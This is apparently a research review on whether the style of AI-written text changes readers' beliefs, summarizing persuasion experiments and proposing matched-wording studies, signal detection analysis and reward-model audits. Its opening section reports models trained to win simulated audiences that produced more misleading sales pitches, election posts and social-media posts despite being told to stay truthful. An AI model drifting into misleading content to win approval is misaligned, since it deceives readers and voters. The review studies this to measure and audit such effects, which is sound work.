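| Task and model | Win rate against original model | Misleading texts before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
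| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading texts became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's abstract correctly reports a 188.6% increase for Qwen's social media posts, but this was a rise from about 2 posts in 100 to 5. The abstract also pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation from Qwen. In the sixth case, Llama won more readers while becoming less misleading, so greater success with an audience doesn't always reduce accuracy.

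Most of the examples are changes to content. One sales pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and a post about a bombing raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80. Some changes were more rhetorical, but they could also add content. One candidate was first described as a "defender of our Constitution" and then as opposing an "assault" on it by the "radical progressive left", which is an accusation the earlier version didn't make.

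The main limitation is that the audiences were simulated. A language model playing a voter may respond to features that real voters ignore or dislike, as the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study did with jargon. El and Zou ran one test in which real people compared sales pitches from the original and trained versions of Llama and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result. They ran no similar test for elections or social media.

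The simulated readers also only chose one text over another, which is closer to approval than to engagement. They never spent time on a post or came back for another. The study shows how competing for an audience's choices can affect a model, but testing the effect of engagement would require training on real or realistic records of how people use a system over time.

### Rhyme and rhythm

None of these studies measured rhyme, meter or the rhythm of prose. The closest evidence is that contrasts such as "X, not Y" have recently become more common in model-written text, but counting them doesn't show which stage of training caused the increase.

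The training formula gives one reason to expect rhyme to spread less easily than length or lists. Training multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, and a model explaining tax law hardly ever rhymes. Suppose one answer in 100,000 rhymes and rhyme raises the score by 0.2. With β = 0.5, the rate would rise only to about 1.5 in 100,000. For half of all answers to rhyme, rhyme would have to raise the score by about 5.8 points, which means people would choose a rhyming answer over an equally good plain one 99.7% of the time.

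With a weak penalty, a smaller preference would be enough in theory, about 61% at β = 0.04. But a model in training learns from the answers it writes, and it may never write the rare rhyming answer that would earn the higher score. Parallel phrases and short, balanced sentences are already common in ordinary prose, so training could increase them much more easily.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' method would work for these features too. Researchers could rewrite answers with and without a balanced rhythm, keeping the claims the same, and compare the reward model's scores with people's choices. They could then count the same patterns in a model's writing before and after preference training. If the reward model gave the pattern higher scores but the trained model's writing didn't change, the penalty or another part of training would be preventing the change.

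## Whether the style of AI text changes beliefs

A short conversation with an AI system can change people's opinions considerably. One possible reason is that the systems write smoothly and confidently, which could make their claims feel true. Another is that they can offer more facts and arguments than a person could in the same time. Most experiments on AI persuasion can't separate the effects of style and content, because they compare whole texts or conversations that differ in both.

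### AI against skilled human persuaders

The strongest evidence that content changes beliefs comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a UK policy proposal, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject.

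The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research, and earned more the closer they came to matching the AI. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after about eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

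| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this approach had worked best in an earlier study led by Hackenburg and published in *Science* in 2025. In that study, conversations with more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. The AI systems had a great advantage over the debaters in providing information, because they wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half.

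To test whether this advantage mattered, the researchers made some of the AI systems write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. These constrained systems were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained ones and no more persuasive than the coached debaters (difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). They also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

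People's ratings of the conversation also suggest that the constraint mainly removed information. Their ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them fell by about half as much.

The experiment shows that AI systems lose much of their persuasiveness when they can write less. It did not hold content constant, and was not meant to. Because the constraint also changed the length of the messages and the speed of the replies, the experiment can't show that the missing claims caused the whole drop. A long message may look thorough even to someone who skims it, and a fast reply may leave people less time to think of objections.

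The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The AI had instructions to explain the concrete effects of a donation. But people rated it higher than the canvassers on every question, including how strongly it stirred their emotions, so we can't tell from the ratings what made them give.

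### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues studied 13 experimental conditions that included both human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims in each condition, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average opinion change. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI systems had no reliable advantage over people.

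The 89% figure describes averages, which hide most of the differences in how much people within a condition already know, how strongly they feel and how closely they read. The number of claims would therefore explain much less about why one person changed their mind and another did not.

The link between the number of claims and persuasion is also a correlation. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make 10, 20 or 30 claims with everything else the same, so those who made more claims may have been more convincing for other reasons, most obviously because they used more words. But when the researchers analysed claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words.

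The coaching results are consistent with this explanation. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, an increase of 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to about 4.6. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. If persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 3 claims to 37 adds roughly 5 points, then going from 3 to 4.6 should add only about 1.

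The constrained AI systems made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but were no more persuasive. The debaters apparently persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or answered the other person's objections more directly. So the number of claims may explain much of the AI systems' lead, but other things also affect how persuasive a conversation is.

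Smooth or confident wording could still have helped the AI systems, since the analysis did not measure every feature of their style. But the constrained systems presumably still wrote fluent, grammatical prose, and this gave them no advantage over the debaters.

### Claims that nobody checks

Claims are content, but a large number of them might persuade the way style does if readers don't examine any of them. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a conversation partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely to people changing their minds.

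More claims could persuade people for any of three reasons, and the data can't distinguish them. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

Only the last of these makes the number of claims work like form. Suppose a chatbot argues for free school meals with 12 statistics. One reader changes their mind because they believe a statistic showing that hungry children learn less. That reader is responding to content, even if the statistic is false and they never check it. Another reader takes in none of the statistics but thinks that anything with so much evidence behind it must be right. The second reader would probably react the same way to 12 statistics that were irrelevant or repeated the same point.

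People's failure to notice false claims fits both readers, because neither checks anything. A follow-up survey gives slight evidence against the idea that sheer quantity impressed people. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if quantity alone had impressed people, the effect of the AI systems should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. When 2,782 people rated their agreement again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person from 7.3 to 0.4. About 14% of the AI systems' effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders', but both remaining effects are so small that these percentages are very uncertain.

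AI systems can now write a long list of facts in a second, so such a list, like smooth prose, is a weaker sign of a strong case than it used to be. The list is also no more reliable than the system that wrote it. In these experiments, some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

### Longer and harder messages

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that the more persuasive messages in a quiz experiment were the more complex ones, the opposite of what we would expect if AI text persuades people because it is easy to read. Each question had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for choosing the right one. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who argued for the right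 answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The experiment had 1,242 participants, 354 of them persuaders.

| Measure | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers who chose the persuader's answer | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| When that answer was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When that answer was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Average words written per question | 70 | 14 |
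| US school grade needed to read the messages | 8.2 | 3.5 |

People who did the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. This fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62% when a person did.

Claude used longer sentences and harder words than the people it outperformed, which counts against the simplest version of the fluency explanation but doesn't rule out every version. Most adults can easily read text at an eighth-grade level, and the readability formula measures only word and sentence length. A full explanation in longer sentences may be easier to follow than a few words that leave out the reasoning. The experiment did not hold content constant, so Claude's longer messages may also have given people more reasons to agree.

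Before these experiments, language models seemed roughly as persuasive as people. In 2024, Carrasco-Farré, whom Liu and colleagues cite, described them as equally persuasive.

The researchers also looked at words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Claude used more of them than people did, and quiz takers more often agreed with persuaders who used more of them. A statistical analysis attributed about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's advantage to these words. However, the analysis was exploratory and correlational, and other results make the explanation doubtful. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer of these words than people did and still changed more minds.

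Claude's advantage began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each quiz question. A more likely explanation than fatigue with Claude's style is that quiz takers noticed some bad advice and became more careful. Their willingness to follow Claude clearly fell only when it argued for wrong answers. Claude did repeat rhetorical patterns and sentence structures more than people did, according to a language model that the researchers used to count them. But if this had tired quiz takers, they should also have become less willing to follow Claude when it was right, and there was no reliable sign of that.

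### Political opinions written with AI

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied text that people read without any conversation. People in the UK each wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political question, and an AI model wrote another expressing the same opinion. The writers could then edit the AI version until it reflected what they thought.

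In the persuasion experiment, 7,996 other people read some of these paragraphs and rated how much they agreed with the opinion before and after reading. The AI-assisted paragraphs, which the AI had written from the writers' bullet points, changed readers' opinions by 1.41 points more on a 0–100 scale than the paragraphs that people had written alone.

The researchers had used earlier readers' ratings to choose two groups of paragraph pairs for this experiment. In 200 pairs, the AI version and the original gave very different impressions of the text and its writer. For example, the AI version might seem much clearer or more confident. In another 200, the two versions gave similar impressions. The AI versions had an advantage of 2.87 points in the first group and no detectable advantage in the second.

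Trust followed the same pattern. In a separate experiment, 802 readers received 20 pence and decided how much to give a paragraph's writer, knowing that the writer would receive triple that amount and could return some of it. They gave writers of AI-assisted paragraphs 2.5 pence more when the AI had changed the impression a lot and 0.6 pence more when it had changed the impression only a little.

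The AI may have persuaded people through added content rather than style. It had only bullet points to work from, so it could add reasons and examples that the writer had left out. In the main study, readers rated AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points higher for informativeness, 9.5 points higher for clarity and 7.8 points higher for the writer's confidence. The pairs that gave the most different impressions therefore probably differed a lot in content as well.

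The 2.87-point advantage may also be partly due to weak original paragraphs, rather than unusually convincing AI prose. AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak.

Part of the main study came closer to isolating style. For some paragraphs, the AI received the writer's full text and was told to rewrite or improve it without changing its length. These rewrites still changed readers' impressions by an average of 5 to 6 points across the scales, compared with about 10 when the AI worked from bullet points. But Röttger and colleagues did not include them in the persuasion experiment, so we don't know whether they affected readers' beliefs.

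### Text passed between AI systems

AI can also make a text more credible while removing information from it. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) tested this by passing texts along a chain of AIs, as in the game of telephone. Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text with instructions to share the important parts with the next AI. After 100 such steps, the model wrote a final version for a human reader. For each type of text, about 200 people read either the original or a final version.

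One experiment used two short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, one full of cautious phrases and the other extremely assertive. The table shows readers' average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, before and after each text passed through the chain.

| Rating | Cautious text | Assertive text |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 → 4.42 | 3.42 → 4.31 |
| Convincing | 3.28 → 4.32 | 3.62 → 4.15 |
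| Would share | 3.19 → 4.20 | 3.10 → 3.65 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 → 2.53 | 3.33 → 3.33 |

Readers found the final versions more credible and more worth sharing, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners after reading them. Willingness fell slightly for the cautious text, though the drop was not statistically significant. Ratings of how convincing a text is may therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes what people do.

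Besides polishing the wording, the model changed how strongly the text made its claim. The researchers had passed ten versions of the text through the chain, with wording that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". By the end, all ten expressed a similar, moderate level of confidence. How strongly a text makes a claim is part of its content, and readers may have found the moderate claim more reasonable. They did say that the final versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence.

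A second experiment used a news article about a plan to renovate three public libraries. The chain cut it from 195 words to about 50 and kept only about 9 of the 26 details the researchers tracked. People who read the final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for those who read the original. They also felt less well informed but supported the plan about as much.

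Removing most of the details made no clear difference to support, but this does not necessarily contradict the idea that more claims persuade more people. The original was a balanced news report that included criticism of the plan, and the chain removed details from both sides. Most readers of the short version still learned that 62% of residents supported the renovation. An argument that lost most of its supporting claims might lose more of its effect.

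### Persuasive explanations of similar length

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying style alone in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They showed 320 people facts about a student or an adult and asked them to judge whether the student had passed a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone also saw a prediction by GPT-4o. Three of the four groups saw an explanation as well, which was neutral for one group, somewhat persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The three kinds of explanation supported the same predictions and were similar in length and reading level.

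The explanations had no detectable effect on how often people were right (*p* = 0.44). They made people more likely to follow the AI's prediction, whether it was right or wrong, but don't seem to have helped them tell when it was right. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may even have made people worse at telling.

This design controls length much better than the other experiments, but the claims could still vary. The researchers asked for different styles without giving the model a fixed list of points to make, so a persuasive explanation could emphasise different facts about the same student. The extremely persuasive explanations also contained exaggeration and manipulative language. The group that saw only the prediction received no explanation, so a difference between it and the other groups could come from the reasons in the explanations as easily as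 from their style.

People also learned after each case whether they had been right. This may have limited the effect of persuasive wording, because they soon found out when a confident explanation supported a wrong answer. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and others, in which people who saw a language model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy.

### Fluent falsehoods

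The experiments on ease of reading raise the possibility that a well-written falsehood will seem true. Zhang and colleagues tested this with short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were accurate, while others contained made-up details, such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty", but were similar in length, tone and scholarly style. The researchers excluded people who said they were experts on the subjects.

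Each of the 81 participants rated three summaries from 0 (completely made up) to 10 (completely factual). One summary had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a display beside it showing how well sources supported the text.

| What readers saw | False text | True text | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
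| Sourcing display | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a label, people rated the false summaries slightly higher than the true ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.43). Some participants said they had judged the texts by how they were written. One found them believable because they were "well written", and another paid attention to how the text "was worded and flowed".

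This is weak evidence that fluency fooled them. A high *p*-value means the results are compatible with no difference, not that there was none. Each person rated only one unlabelled text, so the estimate is imprecise. A *p*-value of 0.43 for a gap of −0.50 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.7 to +0.7. People could therefore have been modestly able to recognise the true summaries, but the experiment was too small to detect this.

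The comparison is also less certain because the true and false summaries covered different subjects. The only unlabelled true text was about quantum computing, while the unlabelled false ones were about silk and matcha. Quantum computing can sound implausible to people who know little about it, so readers could have rated the true text lower because of its subject and seemed worse at telling true from false than they were.

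Even a precise result of zero would not show that fluency caused the failure, because all the summaries here were fluent. Most people have no way of knowing whether China had a Hua Dynasty, so they might have done just as badly with clumsy summaries. To show that fluency was the cause, an experiment would also need less fluent versions of the same summaries, and readers would have to do better with those.

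The sourcing display had a much larger effect. It listed the sources and showed how many claims had been verified, such as "5/5". But the researchers had set it in advance to be correct, so true summaries always got high scores and false ones low scores. The experiment shows that people will use such a display, but they would probably have trusted it just as much if it had been wrong. Only one false text, the one about matcha, was shown with the display.

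Zhang and colleagues separately tested an automatic version on 200 answers written by a language model. The program split each answer into claims, searched the web for each one, and gave more weight to reputable sources that closely matched the claim. It also had the model answer the same question five times and lowered the score if the answers contradicted each other.

The resulting score was little better than guessing. A randomly chosen true answer would score higher than a randomly chosen false one about 54 times in 100, or 47 times without the check for contradictions. One reason is that many web pages can seem to support a popular misconception. The automatic version therefore has the same weakness as a reader who is impressed by a large number of claims.

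### Preferences for AI-written advertisements

People can prefer AI-written text without believing it more. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-generated ads with ads made by people. In the first study, 400 participants saw ads tailored to particular personality traits and chose the AI versions 51.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. In the second, 800 participants saw ads that used general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or to what other people do, and chose the AI versions 59.1% of the time.

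People still preferred the AI ads overall, even though they were less likely to choose an ad when they correctly identified it as AI-made. But the study measured only which ads people preferred, and it did not hold content constant. Participants described the AI ads as more aspirational and better at matching words to images, qualities that involve both the message and its presentation.

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) instructed models to use a "fluency effect" when arguing for false statements. This often made the models more persuasive, but their listeners were other language models. None of these experiments varied rhyme or rhythm on its own, so we can't tell from them how much either adds to the persuasiveness of AI text. The experiments on human sayings don't help much, because they found a much larger effect for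 rhyme than for the A-B-B-A pattern.

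## How to measure the effect of form apart from content

To measure how wording affects belief, a researcher has to change the wording of a claim without changing the claim. The main studies of AI persuasion changed both. Changing only the wording takes some care but no special equipment.

### A matched-wording experiment

The experiment starts with checkable claims, half of them true and half false. Sayings such as "Woes unite foes" are unsuitable because nobody can say whether accepting one is a mistake. Readers should also be unsure about the claims, since wording can do little to change belief in a claim that nearly everyone already accepts or rejects.

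The researcher writes each claim in a plain version and a patterned version, meaning one with a rhyme, a regular rhythm or a figure such as parallelism. Ideally, the same pattern can carry both a true claim and its opposite:

| | Rhyming | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| True | In the heat, crickets chirp to a faster beat | In the heat, crickets chirp at a faster pace |
| False | In the heat, crickets chirp to a slower beat | In the heat, crickets chirp at a slower pace |

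All four sentences have nine words and eleven syllables, and none has an awkward substitute like those in the original rhyme studies.

Separate judges who don't know the study's purpose then check each pair. They say whether one version could be true while the other was false, whether one sounds more certain, and how natural each sounds. The researcher rewrites or drops any pair that fails. This check matters even more when a language model writes the versions. Modzelewski and colleagues had two annotators check 400 texts that models had written to match human originals. Only 88.2% passed on every point, and most of the failures were small changes to the facts. Rewrites meant to be more persuasive were also longer, averaging 87 words compared with 72 for the originals.

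Next, a computer randomly picks which version of each claim a reader sees, so that only wording or chance can explain a difference between the versions. No reader should see both versions of a claim, because comparing them would reveal the purpose of the study. Some readers should see a mixture of plain and patterned claims, and others only one kind, because a mixture may exaggerate the effect of ease.

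Measuring belief beforehand reduces the influence of what people already thought. But showing them the claim then would make it familiar, and repetition alone can raise belief. Researchers can more safely ask a neutral question a few days before the experiment, such as "How does warm weather affect the speed at which crickets chirp?", and hide it among unrelated ones.

The question asked after reading should have the same neutral wording for every reader. If it repeated the rhyme, a high rating might only mean that the reader enjoyed the sentence. Agreeing with the claim counts as accepting it.

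The researcher asks again several weeks later, because a small lasting change may matter more than a large temporary one. If rhyme also helps people remember a claim, the gap between the versions could grow over time. Some people will skip the later survey, so the researcher should check that dropout is similar for each version.

### Readiness to accept and discernment

If readers accept more false claims when the wording is patterned, they may have become worse at telling true from false, or more willing to accept claims of any kind. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two effects.

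The theory assumes that every claim feels more or less plausible to a reader. True claims feel more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader accepts any claim that feels plausible enough to pass a threshold. If *H* is the share of true claims that readers accept and *F* is the share of false claims that they accept, then

*d'* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*)).

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%. Discernment, *d'*, is 0 if readers accept true and false claims equally often, and rises as they get better at telling them apart. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, which is 0 if readers lean neither way and negative if they lean towards "true".

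In an invented example, readers of plain text accept 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The corresponding z values are 0.524 and −0.253, so *d'* is 0.78 and *c* is −0.14. The table adds results for patterned text and, for comparison, text that explains the evidence well.

| Text | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
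| Patterned | 76% | 47% | 0.78 | −0.32 |
| Well-explained evidence | 76% | 34% | 1.12 | −0.15 |

The pattern makes readers accept more claims without helping them tell true from false, while the explanation improves their discernment and barely changes how readily they accept claims. A study that tested only true claims would show the same benefit from both texts, because readers accept 76% of true claims with either one.

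A large shift in the criterion can change the gap between the percentages of true and false claims that readers accept, even when discernment stays the same. Subtracting the percentages would almost work here, since the gap is 30 points for plain text and 29 for patterned text. But if *d'* stayed at 0.78 and *c* fell to −1, readers would accept 92% of true claims and 73% of false ones, and the gap would shrink to 19 points.

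A shift in *c* doesn't prove that readers lowered their standards, because rhyme could produce the same shift by making every claim feel slightly more plausible. The term "readiness to accept" covers both possibilities.

Researchers also need a lot of data to conclude that discernment stayed the same. With 1,000 judgments of true claims and 1,000 of false ones for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the change in *d'* would be about ±0.16, even without allowing for differences between people and claims. The same data would be enough to detect the shift in *c* easily.

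*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists bias towards one's own political side as a third reason for believing false information, besides poor discernment and a low threshold for accepting claims. A study of wording should therefore avoid political claims, or use equal numbers of true claims favouring each side and equal numbers of false ones.

Fort and Shulman (2024) used this method to study ease of processing in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*. They gave 1,019 people an easy or a difficult task and then asked them to spot misinformation. Some read a message written in either simple or pedantic words, and others named either two or eight leaders of technology companies. People who found the task easier felt more able to understand current events, and those who felt more able were better at spotting misinformation.

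Ease could therefore sometimes improve discernment, by giving people the confidence to think a claim through. But the links after the first step are only correlations. People also experienced the ease before they read the claims, not through the claims' wording, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a false claim is itself easy to read.

### How many people and claims

A study has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size 80% of the time. For a comparison of two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

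*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

| Effect size (*d*) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.13 | 930 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

The middle row matches the early estimate for print contrast. Wording could have an even smaller effect, or none. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the results as mixed for contrast and other sources of ease besides repetition.

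A repeated-measures design, in which each person judges some plain claims and some patterned ones, needs fewer people because a general habit of giving high or low ratings cancels out. The total needed is about 15.7 × (1 − *r*) / *d*², where *r* is the correlation between people's average ratings of the two kinds of claim. With *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.13, that is about 465 people, compared with 1,860 split between two separate groups. The drawback is that readers see both styles and can compare them.

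Adding readers can't make up for testing too few claims. Suppose a pattern raises belief by 0.13 standard deviations on average, but its effect varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten claims, chance in which claims were chosen would contribute a standard error of 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. The average effect is less than one and a half times that, so a study could easily miss it even with unlimited readers. Reaching 80% power would take at least 42 claims, and more with a realistic number of readers.

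Such variation is common. Zhang and Schwarz (2020), in *Truth from familiar turns of phrase*, had 329 people judge eight claims in more or less familiar wording. The familiar wording raised acceptance by 37 percentage points for a claim about the solar system, but by only 1 point for a claim about immigrants. An experiment using only one of these claims would have found either a large effect or almost none. The analysis should therefore treat the claims, like the people, as a sample from a larger population, and let the effect of wording differ from claim to claim. Zhang and Schwarz's analysis let overall believability vary between claims, but not the effect of wording.

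### Measuring rhyme, readability and figures

Researchers also need to measure form, both to check that the versions differ as intended and to count patterns in large amounts of AI writing.

A pronouncing dictionary lists the sounds of each word and marks its stressed syllables. To find rhymes, a program can look up the last word of each line and compare the final vowels and consonants, as Hanna and Ameisen did with the Carnegie Mellon University dictionary. It can also use the stress marks for a rough check of meter. But the Carnegie Mellon dictionary records American pronunciation and leaves out many names and new words. Looking up "read" or "record" also doesn't show which pronunciation the writer meant. A program that compares only last words would compare "rabbit" with "it" and miss the rhyme with "grab it". Meter is harder to check than rhyme because a short word such as "can" may be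 stressed in one sentence and unstressed in another.

Readability formulas mostly combine word length and sentence length. The Flesch Reading Ease score, where higher means easier, is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

"Woes unite foes" scores 91 (very easy) on the Flesch reading-ease formula, while "Woes unite enemies" scores 35 (difficult). But the students in McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's study found rhyming and plain sayings about equally easy on average, so the formula doesn't suit single sayings.

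Readability scores have problems with longer texts too. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, who read each newspaper paragraph in either its original or a simplified version. The study then tested whether a larger improvement in a readability score went with a larger improvement in reading ease. For the traditional formulas, two commercial systems and ratings by leading language models, the link was weak and often not statistically significant. The formulas did better on comparisons between unrelated texts, which suggests that they partly measure the topic.

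To count rhetorical figures, researchers need a definition that a computer can apply. Searching for "rather than" is reliable but finds only one kind of contrast, while searching for "not" returns many sentences that contain no figure. A language model can look for figures by meaning, but researchers must then compare its answers with those of trained people. Any count should be per 1,000 words, or a longer text will seem more rhetorical just because it is longer.

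Reading time comes closest to measuring the reader's experience. Gruteke Klein and colleagues recorded how long people looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often they looked back. Simplifying the text reduced reading time by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for other readers. But people also slow down for lines they enjoy. Long words take longer to read in any style, so the versions being compared need words of similar length.

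### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word in its context).

A word's surprisal is calculated from the probability a language model assigns to it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. A text's score is the average over its words. In Gruteke Klein and colleagues' study, surprisal tended to predict reading ease better than any other measure. Average surprisal fell from 5.01 bits per word in the original paragraphs to 4.77 in the simplified ones.

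This makes surprisal a promising measure of fluency, but it has weaknesses. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) notes that surprisal underestimates how much trouble people have with sentences whose grammar they first misread, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Surprisal also depends on the language model used to calculate it. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) argues that for almost any pattern of reading difficulty, some language model exists whose surprisal fits it. The theory then predicts nothing unless researchers have an independent reason for choosing their model. Picking the most accurate model isn't enough, because models that predict text better sometimes predict human reading worse. At a minimum, researchers should choose the model before they see how readers responded.

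Two other problems affect studies of belief in particular. First, surprisal reflects content as well as form. A model trained on text about Osorno will give "Chile" a lower surprisal than "Peru" after "Osorno is a city in". Comparing two wordings of the same claim largely avoids this problem. Second, a published saying may appear many times in the training data, which makes its rhyme very predictable for the model but not for a reader who has never seen it.

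Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people judge claims to be truer when they have lower surprisal. Zhang and Schwarz's study comes closest, although it used word counts instead of a language model. In about six billion words of online news and magazine text, phrases such as "more than" tended to come before larger numbers than phrases such as "less than" did. So "more than 80%" is more familiar than "less than 80%", while "less than" is more familiar with small numbers.

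Those two phrases make different claims, so the researchers needed a number that made both about equally believable. They asked 29 people to guess each figure and used the middle guess, so about half of the readers should have accepted each version. Readers accepted the familiar combinations 74% of the time for large numbers and 71% for small numbers, but accepted the unfamiliar combinations 52% of the time for both.

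The result fits the idea that predictable wording feels true, but the control depends on the guesses of only 29 people. If the main group would have guessed higher numbers for the large figures and lower ones for the small figures, they would have preferred the familiar versions for their content. A second experiment found a similar pattern with numbers taken from students' postcodes, so that nobody could read a message into their choice. But these numbers no longer matched people's guesses. The small ones averaged 23, and it is easier to believe that the authorities audit less than 23% of tax returns than that they audit less than 5%. An experiment with two wordings of exactly the same claim would be more convincing.

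### Auditing a language model

The same matched pairs can show whether training favours patterned wording. An auditor compares a reward model's choices with people's, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for features such as length and jargon, and calculates how often the reward model scores the version with the feature higher and how often it disagrees with the human majority. Both numbers are necessary because the reward model and the people might each choose the rhyme in 60 of 100 pairs and still disagree on 40, if they choose it in different pairs.

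A language model that writes the versions may also fix grammar or smooth the text while removing a rhyme. Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected for such side effects with double rewriting, a method Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed in *RATE*.

An auditor should also test cases where style favors the false answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a test that presents right and wrong answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. In the hardest pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A version for rhyme would pair a plain true claim with a rhyming false one. A reward model that judges only content would pick the true claim equally often whichever claim rhymed.

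The size of the change in score matters, as well as which answer wins. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much one answer's lead over another changes when only surface features change, and whether the preference flips. Suppose a rhyming true answer scores 2.1 and a plain false one scores 1.6. If removing the rhyme lowers the first score to 1.4, the rhyme had added 0.7 points, and the false answer now wins.

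Even if the reward model gives higher scores to answers with a certain pattern, the language model may not have learned to produce it. To find out, the auditor gives the same requests to versions of the language model from before and after preference training, collects many answers from each, and counts how often the pattern appears. Versions from other stages of training would help show where an increase began. Outside researchers can do this only if the developer releases the earlier versions.

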